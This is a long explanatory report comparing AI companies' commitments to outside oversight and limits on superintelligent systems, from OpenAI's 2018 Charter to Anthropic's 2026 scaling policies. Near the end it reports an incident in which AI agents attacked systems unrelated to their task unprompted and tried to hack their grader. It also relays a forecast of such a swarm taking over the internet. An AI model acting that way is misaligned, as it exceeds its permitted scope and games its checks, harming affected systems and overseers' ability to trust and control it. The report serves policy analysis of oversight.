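# AI companies' own proposals for outside oversight and limits on superintelligent systems

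## What does it mean for AI companies to limit themselves?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly argued for outside oversight of those systems and limits on their growth. The limits they propose have shifted from the growth of computing power to the capability of the systems. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that it might at some point be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit "the rate of growth of compute [computing power] used for creating new models". On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

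The 2023 idea would limit how fast companies increase their computing power. In principle, anyone who could count a company's chips and the hours they ran could check whether it had kept to the limit. The 2026 idea would limit how capable the finished system may become, so it needs a test of ability and agreement on how far ahead of people is too far. OpenAI gave no number for either limit.

Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at most intellectual work, but writers set different thresholds. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reserves the term for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. The White House now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).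 Depending on the definition, a pledge about superintelligence could cover only systems that nobody has built yet, or it could include existing chatbots.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a very large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Developers use a training algorithm to set the weights rather than writing them by hand. The algorithm adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts.

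The first stage is pretraining. The model receives text from a very large collection and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to word fragments called tokens). The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this trillions of times. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes the process as training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data.

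The usual score for this stage is the loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word, the loss is the average of −ln p over the test text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one half, the loss drops to about 0.69.

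Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a grader scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *The case for AGI by 2030*, progress in chatbots seemed to slow in 2024 until developers began to teach models to reason in this way, and within a year the models were answering difficult scientific questions better than people with doctorates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to methods that developers apply after pretraining and to extra computing power when a model is used. A limit that counted only pretraining would not cover these methods or the extra computing power.

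Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pretraining a standard network takes about six operations per weight per token of text, so training a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP. A processor performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

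More training compute has made models more capable because it allows for a larger network, which can hold more patterns, and for more text to find them in. Researchers have found that loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, with each tenfold increase in compute bringing a roughly predictable improvement. They call these curves scaling laws, but the curves are regularities in past data that nobody has derived from first principles. They also predict loss much better than they predict any particular skill. Models have nonetheless become more skilled. Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models went from barely producing one coherent line of code to writing most of the software at the large AI companies. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI.

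Better algorithms also increase capability, because they get more from the same number of operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an older essay from Situational Awareness, popularised measuring growth in each in powers of ten and adding the results. If a company uses four times as many operations and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold, but a cap on raw FLOP would count only the fourfold increase in operations.

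### Why speed itself is a worry

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. In its full form, a system would design and develop its own successor without people. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that nobody has reached that point, but they give figures for how much of the work AI already does. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They also report that the length of task a model can reliably finish alone has been doubling about every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. It used to double every seven months, which is a little more than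 threefold growth in a year.

AI models have improved less at judging what to research next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. Its best model in April 2026 made the better suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. People are still needed to choose research directions, but the companies expect to automate the whole process fairly soon. OpenAI reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026), and Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

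A toy calculation shows why this prospect alarms people. Suppose that one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and that each generation doubles the speed of research. The next takes six months, then three, then one and a half, and the total never reaches two years no matter how many generations follow. Real research would not behave like this, because some steps would not speed up. If AI takes over 80% of the work and does it ten times as fast, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times as fast while people do the remaining fifth at their old pace, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic. But a smaller acceleration would still matter. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* estimates that three to five years of algorithmic progress could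 happen in under one.

Safety work has slow steps too, since somebody has to notice a fault, find its cause, try a repair and check that the repair holds in the next model. Legislators take longer still. Favaro and Clark also worry that, with self-improvement, rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less well understood. The pace of AI progress appears to have changed already. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined loss figures that OpenAI had published for 13 models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found the loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The curve alone doesn't show how much of the speed-up is due to AI itself, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names AI's growing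 ability to build the next generation as the main driver.

Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. One way to do this is to set a waiting period after a model is trained, during which its developer may not use it to make later models more capable.

### Proposal, promise, pledge and law

Some texts that people call "commitments" don't require anyone to do anything. It helps to ask who would have to act differently as soon as the text is published.

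A proposal describes what others, or everyone, should do, but it does not bind anyone. OpenAI's November 2026 text is largely a proposal, since the limits it describes would begin only once the companies had agreed on them.

A unilateral promise commits a company regardless of what its rivals do. For example, Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's. Most frontier safety policies are also unilateral promises. In these published documents, a company ties capability thresholds (stated levels of ability) to the safeguards it must have in place by then, or else stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025.

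In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise, often with a government as host. Seven American companies did so at the White House in July 2023. Six AI firms signed another pledge there on 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though a president's presence can make such an occasion look like lawmaking. Unilateral promises and joint pledges are both voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required the company to make.

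A law applies even to companies that never agreed to it, and the state can punish those that break it. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of AI risk management a legal duty.

One document can include several of these kinds of limits. Amodei's September essay has three steps. Anthropic promised to take the first, the second needs the whole industry, and the third needs governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) separates the kinds more clearly, with five principles for legislation under one heading and Anthropic's voluntary actions under another. The principles include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but until a legislature acts, only the voluntary actions could slow Anthropic down.

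Some sentences don't fit neatly into any of the four categories. Favaro and Clark write that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of Anthropic's own conduct, and it depends on means of verification that do not yet exist. It seems fairest to group it with the proposals.

### Seven questions for any commitment

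How much a commitment asks of anyone depends on the answers to seven questions.

1. Whom does it bind? It may be one company, a list of signatories or "every frontier lab". Subsidiaries and contractors matter here too.
2. What must they do? "Act responsibly" names no action. "Start no training run above 10^26 FLOP" does.
3. What sets it off? The trigger could be a date, an accident or a capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Our principles* the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers on serious problems "before proceeding further with our work", but a reader cannot tell what would start such a period.
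4. Which measurement decides? Candidates include FLOP, loss, scores on set tasks, and monitorability, which is how well a developer can observe and understand what its model is doing.
5. Who checks? For the 2023 White House commitments this had no answer. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that some called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.
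6. What follows a breach? It could be a fine, a forced halt or just a bad week in the press.
7. What is the way out? Nearly every commitment has one. OpenAI's is that it may change its principles, provided it is open about when, how and why.

Favaro and Clark independently arrive at part of this list. They write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

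In OpenAI's November 2026 text, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the proposal at least includes a measure, though the measure cannot limit companies until a number is attached to it.

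### One commitment, written twice

Halden Labs is an invented company. Suppose it publishes this:

> We take the risks of self-improving AI seriously. As our models approach critical levels of capability, we will slow development where appropriate and work with independent experts to keep people safe.

Now suppose it publishes this instead:

> If any model that Halden Labs or a subsidiary trains completes 20 or more of the 40 tasks in a sealed research test, we will not use that model in any work on later models for 90 days. An embedded evaluator will hold the test, run it on every new model, inspect our computer logs and publish the findings without our approval. For each day of breach we will pay $5 million from a fund that an outside trustee controls. Our board may end the wait early only if the evaluator agrees in writing. This commitment expires on 31 December 2028.

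| Question | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | "We" | Halden Labs and its subsidiaries |
| What must they do? | Slow down "where appropriate" | Keep the model out of work on later models for 90 days |
| What sets it off? | "Critical levels of capability" | 20 of 40 tasks |
| Which measurement decides? | None | A sealed test, run on every new model |
| Who checks? | Unnamed experts, with no stated powers | An embedded evaluator who can read the logs and publish |
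| What follows a breach? | Nothing | $5 million a day |
| What is the way out? | The word "appropriate" | The evaluator's written consent, or the expiry date |

If a new model completes 22 tasks on 3 May, the precise version bars Halden's researchers from using it to work on its successors until 1 August. If they try in June, the evaluator will find the traces in the logs. Under the vague version, they can carry on as before, and the company can say, without lying, that slowing down was not yet appropriate.

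The precise version could still be weak. Halden might stop training a model at 19 tasks and start using it immediately. Ignoring the entire wait would cost $450 million, roughly what it costs to develop a leading system from scratch, so a company far enough ahead might decide to pay.

Loose wording also has some merit. OpenAI argued in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult. Tests also become outdated quickly. Models' scores on SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years. A company that ties its threshold to one test needs a rule for replacing the test, and Halden's text has none.

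## What did companies promise before 2026, and in what words?

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 Charter, and few texts since have gone as far. OpenAI feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

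The clause in OpenAI's Charter binds only OpenAI and names an action that outsiders could see, but its trigger is much looser. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Nobody can measure that chance directly, so one forecaster might put a rival's at 40% and another at 60%, and only the higher estimate would trigger the clause. The meaning of success is also uncertain. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which differs slightly from the "generally smarter than humans" that OpenAI used in 2023. OpenAI alone would decide whether the rival was value-aligned, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitment.

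OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival is hard to reconcile with another passage of the Charter, which says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to give up a position it considers essential, just when AGI is near, based on its own guess about the rival. That could still be the right decision, since two rushed projects may well be worse than one careful one, but it would take unusual resolve.

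The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 contain no such clause, and Altman did not say in them whether the Charter's clause still applies. The closest they come is that OpenAI expects periods of collaboration with governments and other developers, which would not require it to yield to anyone. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift of focus since 2018, with more weight on economic benefits.

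### OpenAI's two essays of 2023

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay that covered what every leading developer should do about oversight. OpenAI said it was "important" that developers like itself submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and it promised more detail later that year. It was more tentative about review before training: "At some point, it may be important to get independent review". It qualified its proposal to limit the growth of compute with the same words, "At some point, it may be important".

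"At some point" sets no date, and "may be" leaves open whether the time will ever come. The limit also depends on the most advanced developers agreeing to it, so no company is bound until they do. OpenAI used firm wording for audits before release and soft wording for review before training, though only the review comes early enough to stop a dangerous model from being made. An audit before release can keep the model off the market, but by then staff can already use it and thieves can steal it.

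OpenAI also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and it thought major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", though it did not name the scale. It wrote that coordination among developers to slow down at critical junctures "will likely be important", even if solving the technical safety problems did not require it, because society might need time to adapt. It cited its own structure as a reason to believe it could show such restraint. It had capped its shareholders' returns, and the non-profit that governed it could cancel its obligations to them if safety required it.

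Three months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, suggested instead that leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier to "a certain rate per year". Alternatively, major governments could set up one project for many of the existing developers to join. They specified neither a rate nor a unit for measuring capability. A cap of 50% a year makes sense for FLOP, but applying it to capability would first require deciding what makes a model 50% more capable.

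OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" (2023) said that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The proposed agency would have authority over any project above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a system was deployed. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could follow. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and each country would still decide what an AI may say.

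The three authors rejected stopping altogether. They argued that a halt would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then, since the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and the number of developers is growing. The argument partly applies to their own cap, because catching every developer who exceeds a speed limit takes nearly as much monitoring as catching every developer who defies a halt. Developers allowed to continue slowly would have less reason to hide, but falling costs and new entrants would make a cap harder to enforce too.

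### Two joint pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House. They would test their systems before release, with help from outside experts, and share information about risks. They would protect unreleased weights from theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They would also study AI's risks to society and build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

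None of the eight commitments in the White House pledge limited how capable a model may become, or how fast. The companies promised to test their models but didn't say what they would do if a test went badly, so a company could find a model dangerous and release it anyway without breaking that promise. Two months later, Anthropic (2023) contrasted its own promise not to release a model that failed red-teaming (in which experts attack a system to find its dangerous faults) with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". The White House pledge also covered only models more powerful than those already available, and the companies meant it to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

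The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, go a good deal further. The first sixteen signatories were the seven companies from the White House pledge and nine others: xAI and IBM; Cohere, from Canada; Mistral AI, from France; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates; Naver and Samsung Electronics, from South Korea; and Zhipu.ai, from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

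The signatories repeated the eight White House promises as "current best practices". *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, also added commitments on risk thresholds. Before the next summit, in France, each company would publish a safety framework setting out the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it meant to stay below that point. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

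That is a promise to stop, with no exception for when a rival carries on. Its weak point is that each company sets its own threshold, and a company that sets it high enough will never reach it. Companies should set thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and may base them on a model's abilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. The companies accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they didn't settle who would do the assessing. Each must explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part. They may withhold details from the public if publishing would add to the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still share these details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. There is no penalty for breaking the promise,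 and companies may change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided they publish their reasons.

### If-then promises

The Seoul signatories already had an example to follow for the frameworks they promised. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety policy built from if-then promises, on 19 September 2023. The appeal of such promises is that a company can agree on what it would do if a danger arrived without having to agree today that the danger is close.

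Anthropic modeled its graded levels on the American rules for handling dangerous microbes. At AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), where it placed its models at the time, a model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but isn't reliable enough to be of real use to an attacker. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic left ASL-4 for later but promised to define the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

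In the policy's central commitment, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. It defined scaling as any broad increase in capability, whether from more compute or better algorithms, so the company could not avoid the commitment by making its training more efficient. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause.

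To avoid overshooting, Anthropic would test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger. A model that barely passed one test as safe would have four times the effective compute by the next, which is within the sixfold margin, so the warning should come in time. If the warning came before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they could replace it only by amending the policy, with the board's approval. If the model had already gone beyond the next level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

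This text comes closest of all these to the precise version of the invented Halden pledge. It has an action, a trigger and a measurement schedule, but no fine and no evaluator like Halden's. Anthropic ran the tests itself and sent the results to a designated member of staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. At the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet written the Critical safeguards, so the framework required it to "halt further development" at that threshold in all three areas until it had.

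OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement are concrete. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keep up that pace for several months. By the time anyone could confirm such a speed-up, OpenAI might have trained several more generations. The checking is done inside OpenAI, where a group of staff makes recommendations, the leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

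Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take further precautions, if a model came near one of these thresholds before the protections were ready. DeepMind revised the framework twice in 2025, in February to add the danger of models that deceive their developers, and in September to add harmful manipulation of people.

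### The rules on rivals

A company that keeps such a promise may fall behind one that made none. Anthropic addressed this problem in 2023 with a footnote and an emergency clause. In the footnote, it wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The emergency clause covered the case where "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

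By 2025 all three companies had written exceptions into their commitments that depended on what ordinary competitors did. OpenAI wrote that April that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. DeepMind's February 2025 revision treats some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

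In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic says that if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections and creates a serious risk for the world, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The reasoning is that once another developer has created the danger, one more unprotected model adds only a little. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk, including its own systems' share, and press the American government to regulate.

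The marginal argument is sound for any single company, but it works badly when every company uses it. Suppose five companies have such clauses and a sixth has no safeguards. The sixth company's release could allow one of the five to relax its safeguards, which would then give the next company a reason to relax its own, and so on. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it. Each company also judges for itself whether its rival's safeguards are good enough, usually without being able to see them, even though it would gain from relaxing its own.

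Other revisions in this period made Anthropic's policy more flexible and harder for an outsider to check. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. That is a fair point, but judging whether an argument is strong enough takes an expert, while anyone with access to the logs can check whether a test took place on time. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing could not support such an exact figure, and lengthened the three-month interval to six. But the same revision added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two, the lower for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and the higher for those that could make two years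 of progress in one. It also withdrew the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

None of these changes removed the promise to pause. The May 2025 text still required Anthropic to stop training a model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. The policy also provided for an outside firm to check about once a year whether the company had followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

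### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far. The new version lists the protections Anthropic plans to put in place whatever others do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

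Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, the protections for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strongest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

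These rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer pauses and the others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The strength of this argument depends on how much a careful company at the frontier changes what the others do. Anthropic has some evidence that it does, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own. But if other companies follow Anthropic's example, they could also copy a weaker promise.

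The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps only part of the company's earlier pause commitment, in an appendix on competitors. There, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or one associated with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research.

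- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

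Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and two of the rivals are careful but one is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not every competitor has strong protections. People worry most about this kind of close race against a reckless opponent. Neither promise applies when Anthropic cannot tell how its rivals are doing, either, which it admits will happen often. In 2023, Anthropic had to pause except in an extreme emergency. Since 2026, it has had a duty to pause only if it has strong evidence about its competitors.

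In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, and it writes in the policy that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Every company has that freedom, even if it has promised nothing.

The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut too much from the public version for readers to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and the reviewers have needed its approval. These duties give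 outsiders a better view of Anthropic's decisions but don't give anyone outside the company the power to stop a training run.

The table sets the main texts against the seven questions. "Nothing" under breach means that the text itself provides no penalty.

| Text | Whom does it bind? | What must they do? | What sets it off? | Which measurement decides? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? | What is the way out? |
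|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | OpenAI | Stop competing and assist a rival | A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI's estimate of the odds | Nobody | Nothing | OpenAI judges the rival unsafe |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | The most advanced developers, if they agree | Limit compute growth; get review before training | "At some point" | Compute | Independent reviewers, for training plans only | Nothing | "May be important" |
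| OpenAI, May 2023 | Leading developers, if they agree | Keep capability growth under a yearly rate; accept inspection | A threshold with no number | None for capability; compute and energy help to find projects | An international authority | Possible limits on deployment | None, but it is only a proposal |
| White House pledge, July 2023 | Seven companies | Test, secure and report on models | A model beyond the 2023 frontier | None | Nobody in particular | Nothing | Ends when regulation arrives |
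| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Publish a framework; stop if risk stays too high | Each company's own threshold | Each company chooses | Outsiders, "if at all" | Nothing | Approaches "may evolve" |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training or delay release | Warning signs without protections | Set tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute | Staff, board and trust | Internal reporting | Extreme emergency; amendment by the board |
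| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI | Add safeguards at High; halt at Critical until standards exist | High and Critical thresholds | Capability tests | Internal group and board committee | Nothing | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Add protections | Critical Capability Levels | Early-warning tests | Mainly its own staff | Nothing | Other companies do not adopt similar protections |
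| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic | Pause training until security is ready | Capability thresholds | Tests and a written argument | Staff, board and trust; yearly outside check of procedure | Internal correction | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent protections |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic | Publish risk reports; delay in two situations | A clear lead, or careful rivals | Anthropic's judgement of itself and its rivals | As in 2025, plus outside review in some cases | Internal correction; possible public notice | Any close race with a careless rival |

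## What do the companies propose now?

By July 2026 Anthropic's policy obliged it to delay development in only two situations, both of which depended on what its rivals were doing. In September its chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. These positions are consistent, because a company that will not pause alone, for fear that careless rivals would then set the pace of development, has good reason to want rules that slow everyone. Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026 consists of such rules.

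Amodei gave two reasons for the change of tone: AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident cannot confirm that forecast about capability, but it did show that agents can launch attacks without being told to. Amodei writes that milder cases had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

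Pressure also came from inside the companies, where more than 1,100 staff signed an open letter in July about the pace of development. The letter cannot bind their employers, but AI companies compete hard for researchers, and Amodei describes how this gives staff some influence. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about recruits' priorities.

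### Anthropic in June: tests before release

Until that summer Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. It backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so stricter rules might have burdened developers and still missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

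Amodei modelled his plan on how the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make such tests mandatory.

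He would limit the government's power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This caution fits his warning elsewhere in the essay that powerful AI could become "the ultimate tool of autocracy". A government that could block any model for any reason would have a lot of leverage over AI companies.

The plan still leaves a gap around recursive self-improvement, which worried Amodei most by September. The government's power applies to deployment, but recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, which could use an unreleased model to build its successor. The government might well learn of the danger, because the tests cover automated research. But unless the law counted internal use as deployment, the government could only keep the model from customers.

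A testing regime could also become too slow. Amodei names drugs alongside cars and aeroplanes as products whose regulation AI should resemble, but later in the same essay he complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that candidates often fail. Companies replace frontier models within months, so even a much faster version of that process could leave testers judging obsolete systems. Amodei answers that he is more concerned about delay in medicine, but more concerned about regulators missing dangers in AI itself.

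He thought the most powerful systems might one day be less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. They would then need stricter rules, but in June he thought it was too early to design them.

### Anthropic in September: a slower pace

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei turned from finished models to the process that produces them. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

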